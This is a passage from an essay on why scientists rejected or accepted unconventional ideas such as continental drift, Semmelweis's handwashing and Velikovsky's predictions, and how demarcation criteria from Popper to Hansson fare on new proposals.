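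Opinion was more favourable in some other countries. Carozzi (1985), in *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift*, finds that Swiss geologists adopted drift quickly because it helped explain the structure of the Alps, and that Dutch geologists liked it because it made sense of the Indonesian islands. The Spanish were receptive too. In France the few comments were lofty and sceptical, and Belgian geologists thought the symmetry of the Earth's surface ruled out the break-up of an original continent. Language and resentment left over from the First World War influenced these reactions, but so did local geology, since geologists were more willing to consider drift if it could solve a problem posed by their own rocks. Because geologists disagreed, it is hard to argue that the published evidence compelled anyone to reject drift.

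### Was the missing mechanism the reason?

Geologists were debating several forces that could move continents when they rejected continental drift. Oreskes therefore says the standard explanation for the rejection, that nobody knew of such a force, is false. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer beneath them. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that radioactive heat periodically melts that layer, allowing even weak forces to shift the continents. Holmes proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust. In his account, these currents rise beneath mid-ocean ridges, sink beneath the deep ocean trenches and drag the continents along between them.

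Jeffreys argued that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as if it were stiff, which seemed to rule out currents. Holmes replied that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow, steady stress. Scandinavia has been rising since the ice sheet that weighed it down melted, which was already some evidence of flow.

Oreskes attributes the hostility in the United States to three earlier commitments. First, American geologists prized a method of weighing several hypotheses against each other, and Wegener seemed to have chosen one and then looked for support. Second, they used the present to interpret the past, for instance by inferring ancient climates from fossil animals, and drift threatened to make such inferences unreliable. Third, they held a version of isostasy in which mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. American surveyors had used this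 assumption to predict gravity across the country very accurately, but it did not fit with drift, which would squeeze the crust and thicken it in some places. A rival version of isostasy allowed for varying thickness, but the Americans kept the assumption that had worked for them and rejected drift. This is another example of the Duhem problem, and their choice wasn't foolish given their data.

The point about method is less convincing. Rollin Chamberlin, who listed eighteen objections to continental drift in 1926, was the son of the man who had named the method of multiple hypotheses. But the philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Fano and Macchia cite, thinks Chamberlin was much more interested in protecting his father's theory of how the Earth formed than in following that method.

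Critics had some reason to object that continental drift lacked a mechanism, even though several had been proposed. Daly's and Joly's were speculative, and Holmes did not present his until the end of 1927 or publish it in full until 1931. But critics did not hold the accepted American theory of mountains to the same standard. It explained how thick piles of sediment collect at the edges of continents but was vague about what then lifts them into mountain ranges.

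### The evidence of the 1950s and 1960s

The evidence that settled the question came mostly from instruments and surveys that did not exist in 1926. The first new evidence came from rock magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction. The field is level near the equator and steep near the poles, so old lava records roughly the latitude at which it cooled. This gave geologists a way to measure past positions without relying on fossils, climates or coastlines. Two British groups, under Patrick Blackett in London and Keith Runcorn in Cambridge and later Newcastle, found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. The poles might have wandered while the continents stayed still, but that would have left the same track in every continent's rocks. By the late 1950s, comparisons involving India and Australia pointed to moving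 continents.

Mapping of the sea floor showed where movement could begin. In the early 1950s Marie Tharp of Columbia University plotted depth soundings across the Atlantic and found a deep valley running along the crest of the mid-ocean ridge. Her colleague Bruce Heezen at first dismissed the finding because it looked too much like continental drift. Then a map of earthquakes, drawn to the same scale, showed that they lay along the valley. The American geologist Harry Hess proposed in the early 1960s that new sea floor forms at the ridges, moves outwards and sinks at the trenches. This removed the old objection that continents could not plough through rock, because in Hess's account they travel with the floor.

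In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently the Canadian Lawrence Morley, turned Hess's idea into a testable prediction. Geophysicists had established that the Earth's magnetic field reverses direction from time to time. If sea floor forms at a ridge while this happens, the two sides of the ridge should carry symmetrical, parallel stripes of normally and reversely magnetised rock, with widths proportional to the time between reversals. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so if each side moves at 2 centimetres a year, the newest stripe should reach about 16 kilometres from the ridge. The US Navy had been paying for magnetic surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and by 1966 scientists had found the pattern in the data and used it to work out how many centimetres the sea floor spreads each year.

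Earthquake records showed which way the sea floor was moving and what happened to old sea floor. In 1967 the seismologist Lynn Sykes studied breaks that offset the mid-ocean ridges. He found that their two sides were slipping in the direction that spreading required, which was opposite to the direction that a simple tearing of the ridge would produce. In 1968 Sykes and two colleagues interpreted the sloping zones of deep earthquakes beneath ocean trenches as sinking slabs of sea floor. Much of their data came from a seismograph network that the United States had built to detect nuclear tests.

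In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed that rigid plates rotating on a sphere could account for the movements. Their papers described how the plates move but not what drives them. Geologists had supposedly rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, yet most accepted plate tectonics while geophysicists were still arguing about the driving forces. By then geologists had far better evidence of the movement itself.

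### What a fair geologist should have concluded in 1926

Scientists had decent reasons to reject continental drift when Wegener proposed it. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents, and his best direct measurement was doubtful. The fit of the coastlines could have been luck, and many thought sunken land connections explained the matching fossils on different continents. Scientists also had no technique for testing the idea rigorously, according to one of the historians' explanations that Pellegrini (2019) collects in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*.

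Fano and Macchia make the opposite case with Bayes' rule. They start drift at 5 per cent, odds of 1 to 19, and estimate a likelihood ratio for each line of evidence available around 1930. Ancient climates, fossils and matching rocks each get a ratio of 9, and the coastlines get 2.25. On the other side, the lack of direct evidence of movement gets 1/9 and the American gravity data get 4/9:

1/19 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 2.25 × 1/9 × 4/9 = 81/19

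That is a probability of 81 per cent, and they conclude that rejecting drift was not rational.

The calculation helps locate the disagreement but can't settle it, because the result depends heavily on the inputs. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the lines of evidence are independent. A sunken land connection would explain both the matching rocks and the matching fossils, so a geologist who took that possibility seriously should count them as one line of evidence, which cuts the result to 32 per cent. If the evidence from ancient climates is counted with them too, the probability of drift falls back to 5 per cent. An equally large correction raises the result. The lack of direct evidence counts heavily against continents that move twenty metres a year, but hardly at all against continents that move a few centimetres a year. Dropping that factor raises the probability from 81 to 97 per cent.

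A fair geologist in 1926 should probably have refused to believe Wegener's theory as he stated it, but also refused to call continental movement impossible. Jeffreys had shown that particular forces were too weak, not that no force could be strong enough, and the older theory had collapsed for separate reasons. Some Americans took this middle view. In *Plate tectonics*, Oreskes (2011) quotes the geologist Chester Longwell, who wrote in 1926 that the displacement hypothesis in its general form promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas". Fano and Macchia fall back on a similar position when they add that it was at least rational to pursue drift. Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* that a scientist can pursue a theory without accepting it.

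Contempt for continental drift was harder to justify by the mid-1930s. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had compared the rocks of Africa and South America in detail in 1927, and Holmes had published a mechanism for drift that nobody had shown to be impossible. Yet du Toit's 1937 book synthesizing the evidence had little effect in North America.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis had extensive data and a treatment that worked, but his explanation made little sense to most of his colleagues.

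The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From 1840, doctors and medical students trained in the first and midwives trained in the second. The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived. Many died of childbed fever, an infection following birth. The James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* gives the death rates for 1840 to 1846 as 98.4 per 1,000 births in the first clinic and 36.2 in the second. When the authorities once made the two clinics swap wards, the higher death rate moved with the doctors to their new ward.

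In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed the same changes as the bodies of the dead mothers. Unlike midwives, doctors and students did autopsies, and Semmelweis, then the assistant physician in the first clinic, concluded that they were carrying particles from corpses to the women they examined. In mid-May he began requiring everyone to wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

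Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the first clinic's mortality from the monthly records and got a somewhat higher figure for the early years than the library's.

| Period | First clinic | Deaths / women admitted | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | Autopsies, no washing | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
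| November 1846 – March 1847 | Few autopsies, no washing | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | Autopsies resume, no washing | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Washing begins mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

Mortality fell by more than half in the winter of 1846–47, before anyone washed in chlorine, which complicates the case for chlorine washing. Semmelweis explained that the assistant who replaced him in those months seldom did autopsies, so both the fall and the rise after Semmelweis returned fitted his theory. But a sceptic could equally conclude that the disease came and went by itself.

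### What his critics actually argued

According to *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020), the main objection was that the doctrine didn't follow from the clinic's numbers. When Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had watched the handwashing begin, published the yearly figures in April 1849, a Paris medical journal replied that the doctrine might be true, but that epidemics of childbed fever were known to fluctuate too unpredictably for the figures to prove it. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, objected on the same ground. An earlier announcement by one of Semmelweis's allies had not helped, because it treated two very bad months in the spring of 1847 as typical of the period before handwashing and ignored the three good months that preceded them.

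Comparison with the second clinic partly answers the Paris editors, because a passing epidemic should have affected both clinics. In 1848, mortality was 1.3 per cent in each. Since the early 1840s it had fallen by about 8.6 percentage points in the first clinic and by about 2.3 in the second, which did not yet use chlorine. The critics had a point, since something other than washing may account for roughly a quarter of the first clinic's improvement. But it could not explain why the gap between the clinics disappeared. Stang and colleagues note that healthier women tried to avoid the first clinic because of its reputation, which makes the comparison imperfect. However, the first clinic had also been sending many of its sick women to other wards, and their deaths were left out of its figures, so its earlier mortality was higher than those figures show.

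Critics also rejected Semmelweis's theory of the cause. In October 1847 staff examined a patient with an infected cancer of the womb and then twelve other women, eleven of whom fell ill. Semmelweis then widened his theory from corpses to any decaying animal matter, and from 1850 he insisted that this caused every case. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, points out that this was false as physicians then defined the disease. They identified it by symptoms and autopsy findings, which could have many causes. Semmelweis made his claim true by defining childbed fever as the fever that decaying matter produces, which one critic called a verbal trick.

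Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant and opposed his theory, listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever, including emotional disturbance, chills and mistakes in diet. Infection from corpses was twenty-eighth. But Braun was closer than Semmelweis to the truth about the living cause of the infection. He took seriously the idea that microscopic parasites might carry the disease, and Semmelweis dismissed that part of his account. In the 1860s Carl Mayrhofer, working under Braun, found micro-organisms in the discharges of women with childbed fever and produced a similar disease in rabbits by injecting the organisms.

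Deaths in the first clinic stayed low after Semmelweis left, contrary to the popular story that the hospital dropped the washing and deaths rose again. Semmelweis himself wrote that Braun had abandoned the washing. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, found that from April 1849 to the end of 1853 the clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. A return to the mortality of 1846 would have meant about 2,200 more. Braun wrote that he enforced the washing strictly, and the figures are consistent with that, though he also improved the ventilation and wanted to keep students who had handled corpses that day away from patients.

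Late publication is another common explanation for the resistance to Semmelweis, since his book did not appear until October 1860. The delay surely lost him readers, but Wieger's article had published the essential figures eleven years earlier without persuading the Paris editors. Historians also disagree about how well he reasoned. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, which would make the resistance less puzzling. Kadar and Croft reply that part of her case, the claim that he had already announced two other single causes, rests on a mistaken account of what he published and when.

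### When it is fair to demand a mechanism

Demanding a mechanism, one of the norms on Gradowski's list, is reasonable to a point, because a claim that fits what scientists already know about causes is more likely to be true. How much a missing mechanism should count against a claim depends on how complete that knowledge is. In 1850 nobody had established what infection was, so a physician's inability to explain why chlorine worked was weak evidence that it didn't. Jeffreys had a stronger argument against Wegener, because he could calculate the forces Wegener named. His argument became weak only when he extended it to forces nobody had calculated.

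Evidence for an effect can also be strong enough for people to accept the effect without knowing its mechanism. Semmelweis had such evidence by 1848, but Wegener never did, because no one could observe a continent moving in his lifetime. A hospital could also adopt Semmelweis's handwashing without accepting his theory. Braun rejected the theory but, by his own account, continued the washing with chlorine.

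## Philosophers' criteria applied at the time of proposal

The disputes over Wegener and Semmelweis depended on details of geology and obstetrics that few outsiders could judge. Philosophers of science have looked for a rule for recognising pseudoscience that a judge, an editor or a patient could use without becoming a specialist. Their rules mostly work well on old cases but are harder to apply to new proposals, because most of the rules require information that nobody has yet.

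| Criterion | What one has to find out | When one can find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability (Popper) | Whether any possible observation would contradict the theory | At once |
| Puzzle-solving (Kuhn) | Whether failures give researchers problems they can work on | Once people have practised the field for a while |
| Progress and effort (Thagard) | Whether the field has advanced, and whether its community tries to improve it | After years, often decades |
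| Progressive research programmes (Lakatos) | Whether successive versions of the theory make new predictions that succeed | Over years or decades, and never finally |
| Conflict with the best knowledge (Hansson) | Whether the claim contradicts the most reliable knowledge available and belongs to a doctrine that its advocates present as reliable | The conflict at once, the doctrine only when it has advocates |

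### Falsifiability

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it. His example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implied that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by a definite amount. Photographs that astronomers took of the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted this prediction. Popper thought Freud's psychoanalysis and Marxist theories of history were too vague for any observation to contradict.

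In Popper's last statement of the rule, only the logical relation between the theory and possible reports of observations matters. Anyone who understands a theory can therefore apply the rule to it on the day it is proposed, without any data. But a theory can pass and still be hopeless. Popper's favourite example of a pseudoscience was astrology, and he said that astrologers kept their forecasts too vague to refute. Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science, pointed out that in the centuries when astrology was respectable, its practitioners made many forecasts that flatly failed, and admitted it. Astrology is therefore falsifiable, and researchers have falsified it. In a double-blind test that the physicist Shawn Carlson published in *Nature* in 1985, astrologers tried to match birth charts to personality profiles and did no better than chance.

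In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1983) argues that people count as scientific by Popper's rule if they can name some observation, however unlikely, that would change their minds. He lists many who would qualify, including flat-Earthers, water diviners, Loch Ness monster hunters and builders of perpetual-motion machines. Laudan adds that being highly testable does not make a theory more worthy of belief.

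According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper answered this objection by saying that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation. This works well enough for modern astrology, but it gives up the rule's main attraction, because nobody can see how promoters will respond to a refutation until one has occurred.

Popper's rule can also exclude good theories, particularly young ones. Many physicists consider string theory, an attempt to unify the forces of physics, scientific although nobody can test it at present. Popper allowed that a metaphysical idea may become testable later, as the idea of moving continents arguably did once geologists could measure the magnetism of old rocks. A reader can also misjudge what a theory excludes. In 1976, more than a century after Darwin published, Popper wrote that Darwinism was not a testable scientific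 theory. He took this back in a lecture the following year and called natural selection testable but "difficult to test".

### Puzzles, and communities that stand still

In a paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Kuhn agreed with Popper that astrology was not a science, but for a different reason. He argued that scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*, taking the current theory for granted and using it to solve puzzles. If a chemist guesses wrongly about the contents of a sample, colleagues blame the chemist rather than chemistry.

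When an astronomer's prediction failed, he could re-examine old observations, make new measurements or adjust the theory's geometry, and for more than a thousand years astronomers did all of these. An astrologer could reasonably explain a failed forecast too, because the client might not know the exact minute of birth and the tables of planetary positions were poor. But there were so many possible sources of error, most of them out of the astrologer's control, that no one could use a single failure to improve the method. Kuhn concluded that astrology would not have been a science even if the stars did control human lives.

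That conclusion shows how little the criterion has to do with truth. Kuhn put medicine, as doctors practised it until little more than a century before he wrote, in the same class as astrology. They had rules of thumb that sometimes worked and no means of learning from particular failures. Semmelweis's Vienna falls within that period, so a reader who used Kuhn's criterion as a filter in 1847 would have had a reason to ignore a discovery that saved lives. The criterion also needs a tradition of research to examine, and a new proposal doesn't have one. (Popper disliked it on other grounds. He thought astrologers did solve puzzles, so that Kuhn would have to let them in.)

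Writing about astrology in 1978, Paul Thagard proposed judging a theory by both its record and the behaviour of the people who hold it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a field is pseudoscientific if it fails to progress and its practitioners make little attempt to solve its problems, show no concern for how it compares with other theories, and are selective about the evidence. This fits modern astrology well. It also doesn't count a field as pseudoscientific if its members work hard but make no progress, which seems right.

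Thagard's test goes wrong with ideas that hardly anyone is working on. The proposal that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, one of Gradowski's examples, dates from 1859 and had made almost no progress by 1950. Few people were trying to develop it or compare it with rival explanations. Although correct, it would have come close to failing both parts of the test, mostly because it lacked a community of researchers. A new proposal is in the same position, since its only supporter may be the person who made it. Thagard later replaced the two-part test with a longer list of criteria.

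### Lakatos and research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought that Popper and Kuhn had both assessed the wrong thing. He argued that one should judge a *research programme*, a series of theories that share the same central claims, by the direction in which it develops, rather than judge a single theory at a single moment.

A programme has three parts. The *hard core* is the set of claims its members have decided not to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and law of gravity. Around it is a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions about things like instruments, the atmosphere and the number of planets. The members also share a *heuristic*, a set of methods and hints for dealing with problems. When a prediction fails, they leave the core alone and use the heuristic to work out what to change in the belt. If a planet departs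 from its predicted orbit, for example, a Newtonian would look for another body whose gravity is pulling on it.

Popper regarded many such rescues as cheating. Lakatos thought they were normal and often right, because every theory faces awkward facts from the start. Newton's theory could not properly account for the Moon's motion when he published it. For Lakatos, what matters is what the rescue leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives his definition in two steps:

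- A programme is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts something novel, meaning something that earlier versions, rival programmes and common opinion did not lead anyone to expect.
- It is *empirically progressive* if some of those novel predictions turn out to be true.

A research programme is *progressive* if it makes novel predictions and some of them are confirmed. It is *degenerating* if its members only adjust it to fit facts that are already known, or if its novel predictions keep failing.

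This partly answers the Duhem problem. Le Verrier twice defended Newton's laws by adding an unseen planet to the protective belt. Both additions were theoretically progressive, because each implied a planet that astronomers could look for. Astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan, so only the first addition was empirically progressive. A believer who says that sea serpents' bones sink is in the same position as Le Verrier with Vulcan. The claim implies that there are bones on the sea floor, but nobody has dredged any up.

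Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. In a 1973 broadcast, preserved as LSE's *"Science and Pseudoscience" BBC Radio Talk*, he says that Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate the return to the minute. He exaggerates, since Halley expected the comet around the end of 1758, and the French astronomers who refined his calculation were still off by about a month. But the comet did return, and no other theory of comets had given anyone reason to expect it then. Lakatos's standard example of failure was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country. When neither happened, they explained the failures in ways that, in Lakatos's view, predicted nothing new.

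Bayes' rule helps explain why fitting a known fact counts for less than predicting a new one. If people are free to adjust a theory until it fits, they will probably succeed whether or not the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They can't adjust a theory to fit a comet that hasn't arrived. On this reasoning, though, the date of the discovery matters less than whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Lakatos later adopted a similar view at the suggestion of his colleague Elie Zahar. Astronomers had known about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it, so under the original definition of novelty he would have got no credit for the explanation.

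When a theory is first proposed, one can see whether it predicts anything surprising, which is half of the test, but the other half can only be judged later. Lakatos acknowledged this in the broadcast, saying that his method offers no "instant rationality". He wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, because a programme may take decades to produce its first success. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he adds that one can be wise only after the event, and that a programme that has fallen far behind may still make a comeback.

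In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported that average scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next in many countries, a change far too fast for heredity to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the environmental programme ahead. Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, so this one does not refute it, but someone who had used the theory in 1974 to decide which programme to fund would have chosen the wrong one.

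Lakatos writes that a brilliant school of scholars, with a rich society to pay for a few well-planned tests, might succeed in pushing any fantastic programme ahead. If so, a programme's record depends partly on its budget and the talent it attracts. A correct idea that nobody funds makes no progress, so its record looks much like that of a wrong idea.

### When to give up

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher and a friend of Lakatos, thought that the leniency made the criterion useless. In the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited, he argued that what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a long advance, so a bad record is never a reason to abandon a programme unless there is a time limit. He thought any limit would be arbitrary, because if it is reasonable to wait ten years for a programme to recover, it is also reasonable to wait eleven. He called the standard without a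 limit a "verbal ornament" because it had no practical force. Adding a limit would expose Lakatos to the complaint he had made against Popper, that people would abandon good theories too soon.

The history supports Feyerabend, because no single time limit would have protected the correct ideas without also prolonging some hopeless searches. Continental drift was proposed in 1912, and the magnetic stripes that supported it came 54 years later, in 1966. A limit that long would have kept astronomers looking for Vulcan from 1859 until 1913. Magnetic sensing in birds would have needed a limit of 107 years.

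Kuhn similarly objected that Lakatos had to supply criteria scientists could use at the time. Lakatos replied that he had, since scientists can already tell whether a programme has been predicting new facts or only explaining them after they were discovered. But he declined to tell scientists which programme to work on. He thought a scientist could stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, provided that everyone kept an honest public record of how the rival programmes were doing. He considered this risky, but dishonest only if the scientist hid the programme's poor record.

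This works as a defence of the individual scientist, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to allocate money or journal space. In the same reply, Lakatos said that editors should refuse papers from people who persist with a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse them grants. But editors and foundations would need to know when to start refusing, which is the question Feyerabend had raised. Their refusals would also make the programme less likely to recover, so the judgement against it would be partly self-fulfilling.

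Feyerabend and Lakatos had planned to settle the matter in a joint book, with Feyerabend attacking and Lakatos replying. Motterlini (2013) records that Lakatos died suddenly in February 1974 without having written his part. Feyerabend published his half the next year as *Against Method*. Laudan later separated the decision to work on a theory from the decision to accept it. This removes some of the difficulty, because it can make sense to continue some work on a programme long after one has stopped believing in it.

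### Velikovsky's successful predictions

Lakatos said that a few stunning predictions are what count. By that standard, Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychoanalyst by training, deserves attention. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he argued from ancient myths and scriptures that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, and that Venus had passed close to the Earth in about 1500 BC and caused the disasters in the Book of Exodus. The book infuriated astronomers, but some of what Velikovsky expected was later found.

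Velikovsky had deposited the text of a 1953 lecture with the physicist Valentine Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz. Their letter to *Science*, *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus* (Bargmann and Motz, 1962), reports that he said in the lecture that Jupiter probably sends out radio noise, and that in June 1954 he asked Einstein to help get someone to look for it. In April 1955 two radio astronomers announced that they had detected strong signals from Jupiter by chance. Velikovsky's book had also said that the surface of Venus must be very hot. The cloud tops were known to be at −25°C, and estimates for the surface in the 1950s ranged from about 17°C to 30°C. By 1961 astronomers had measurements of nearly 600 kelvin, or more than 300°C.

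Bargmann and Motz wanted to establish that Velikovsky had made the predictions first, and they asked scientists to re-examine his other conclusions objectively, though they did not accept his theories. The predictions were public, they came before the discoveries, and most astronomers had expected something else, so they look like novel facts in Lakatos's sense. Yet Velikovsky's theory that Venus came out of Jupiter within human memory was wrong.

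The successes gave the theory little support because both predictions were vague. Velikovsky gave no temperature for Venus and no frequency or strength for Jupiter's signals. Suppose each prediction was certain to come true if the theory was correct and had a one-in-four chance if it was false. Each success would then multiply the theory's odds by 4, and both together by 16. If the theory started at odds of 1 to 100,000, since it contradicted much of what astronomers knew about how planets move, it would finish at 16 to 100,000, or about 1 chance in 6,000. Halley's successful prediction of the year a comet would return supported his theory far more, because a guessed year would very probably have been wrong.

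Even a factor of 16 is generous. In the passage that Bargmann and Motz quote, Velikovsky expects radio noise because Jupiter is cold but its gases are in motion, and because the Sun and stars emit such noise too. He gave electromagnetic forces a large role in the solar system, but nothing in that passage depends on Venus having come out of Jupiter. If Jupiter would be just as likely to emit radio waves without the ejection, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the successful prediction is no evidence for the ejection.

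The heat of Venus is a better case for Velikovsky, since a planet with such a violent recent past ought to be hot, but it can also be explained without collisions. The astronomer Rupert Wildt had argued in 1940 that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of Venus might trap enough sunlight to raise the surface above the boiling point of water, so the prediction was less novel than it seemed in 1962. Planetary scientists now explain the temperature by a much stronger version of this greenhouse effect.

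The calculation must also include failed predictions. Velikovsky expected hydrocarbons in the clouds of Venus, which turned out to consist mainly of sulphuric acid. If the chance of hydrocarbons was 80 per cent under his theory and 5 per cent otherwise, their absence would multiply the theory's odds by 0.2/0.95, or about a fifth, and reduce the combined factor from 16 to a little over 3. Venus also has the most nearly circular orbit of any planet, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it was recently a comet.

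Lakatos allowed for such cases in a footnote, where he counts a programme as degenerating even if it anticipates novel facts, when it does so in a patched-up way rather than through a coherent plan of development. Velikovsky's followers had no method that produced one prediction after another. Gradowski quotes the journalist Richard Kerr, who observed in 1980 that in less than a decade nearly all earth scientists had accepted that continents move, whereas after 18 years of spacecraft studies of Venus "the fringe still stands alone". The footnote classifies Velikovsky's programme correctly, but applying it means judging whether a prediction really follows from a theory's central ideas. In 1962 that took a fair amount of physics, so the criterion could no longer be applied without knowing the subject.

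### Lists of criteria, and Hansson's definition

Because any single test lets some pseudoscience through, many philosophers use lists of criteria instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces one that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson drew up in 1983. Its seven signs of pseudoscience include reliance on authority, experiments that others cannot repeat, handpicked examples, unwillingness to test, and disregard of evidence against the theory. Homeopathy and astrology show several of them.

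Some correct proposals also showed these signs. Chladni relied on falls of stones that nobody could repeat, and critics accused Wegener, with some justification, of picking examples that suited his theory. It is also unclear how many signs are enough to identify pseudoscience and whether they all count equally. Two philosophers have suggested giving each criterion a weight and setting a threshold, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weights. The lists have also kept growing. In 2017, Angelo Fasce collected 70 different criteria from 21 published lists. Several of Hansson's seven criteria concern how people behave, so they share the weaknesses of behavioural checklists, and most can be applied only when there is a history of behaviour to examine.

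Hansson also proposed the definition based on a doctrine and how its advocates present it. In the later version, a claim counts as unscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject. Applying the definition requires asking what the specialists know, as Hansson intends. He thinks the metaphor of demarcation is misleading because anyone can see a marked border without training.

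The definition applies equally well to creationism and Holocaust denial, although biologists and historians use quite different methods. It also allows a claim to be science at one time and pseudoscience later. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who insisted today that it was exactly true would be promoting pseudoscience.

Anyone can check on the day of proposal whether an idea conflicts with current knowledge, but the check is nearly useless here because every unconventional proposal conflicts with what most specialists believe. The other condition helps more, because it requires a doctrine with a sustained campaign behind it. A single new paper does not meet that condition, so Hansson's definition would rarely apply to anything on its first day. A correct idea could still count as pseudoscience later. An American geologist of 1930 who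 sincerely took fixed continents to be the most reliable knowledge available could have used the definition against the advocates of drift. Hansson accepts that a claim's status can change in either direction, which is consistent, but it means that a claim can be pseudoscience in his sense and still be true.

### Is demarcation a pseudo-problem?

Laudan concluded from the failures up to 1983 that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Aristotle and most of his successors until the nineteenth century distinguished science by its certainty. Once scientists admitted that their theories might be wrong, philosophers turned to scientific method, but couldn't agree on what the method was. In the twentieth century, the logical positivists and then Popper stopped asking whether a theory had good evidence and asked only whether evidence could bear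 on it. By that standard, the claim that the Earth is flat counts as scientific, because evidence can bear on it.

Laudan also argues that any criterion must match the way people ordinarily sort clear cases, identify some respect in which science is better founded than other beliefs, and state conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. Conditions that are only necessary could show that astrology is not a science but never that physics is one, while conditions that are only sufficient could never rule astrology out. He doubts that conditions both necessary and sufficient exist, because the things people call science are too varied. Only some sciences make surprising predictions, and carpenters have better evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint than cosmologists have for some of their assumptions.

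Laudan advised dropping the word "pseudoscience" and asking directly whether a claim has good evidence. In December 1981, a federal judge in Arkansas heard a challenge to a law that required schools to teach "creation science", and the philosopher Michael Ruse testified that creationism was unscientific, partly because nobody could falsify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this prompted Laudan's paper. In Laudan's view, such doctrines are usually testable, and the problem is that they have failed the tests.

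In 2013 Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry published *Philosophy of Pseudoscience*, a collection of replies to Laudan. A common theme is that he asked for too much. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no feature belongs to all games and only to games, yet people use the word "game" without difficulty because games resemble one another in overlapping ways. Pigliucci argues that "science" and "pseudoscience" may be words of this kind, with clear cases at the ends and doubtful ones in between. Martin Mahner's chapter lists some twenty features one might look for.

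Boudry distinguishes two borders that Laudan treated together. The first separates science from other respectable ways of finding things out, such as carpentry and literary scholarship, and Boudry agrees that little depends on where it lies. The second separates sound inquiry from its imitations. The mitre joint example shows only that the first border is blurred. Hansson answers the example in a similar way, by grouping science with other practices that aim to find facts, including journalism and a mechanic's search for a fault.

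Defenders of the word "pseudoscience" also say that it marks a real difference among errors. Pseudoscientific doctrines tend to include ways of explaining away criticism, so ordinary argument has little effect on the people who hold them. That is a practical reason to distinguish them from honest mistakes, even if both are equally false.

Hansson's strongest evidence against Laudan's claim that "pseudoscience" is an empty word is that people who disagree about its definition apply it to the same things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observes that scholars who share no general criterion nearly all class creationism, astrology, homeopathy and dowsing as pseudosciences. Kuhn had noticed the same kind of agreement between himself and Popper.

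But nearly everything on Hansson's list has been around for decades, so researchers have had plenty of time to test it. The agreement may come from knowing how those tests turned out, and if so, it would be little help in judging a new proposal. Laudan's advice still seems sound for new proposals. Once readers know how strong the evidence for a claim is, they learn little more about its chances of being right from being told whether it is science.

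### The dispute over integrated information theory

There is no agreement on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Tononi starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified, and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. Most other theories of consciousness start from what the brain does. He concludes that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory expresses this as a quantity called Φ (phi). It implies that some quite simple arrangements of components would be conscious to a degree, even though they do nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepts this, but many of his critics consider it a reason to reject the theory.

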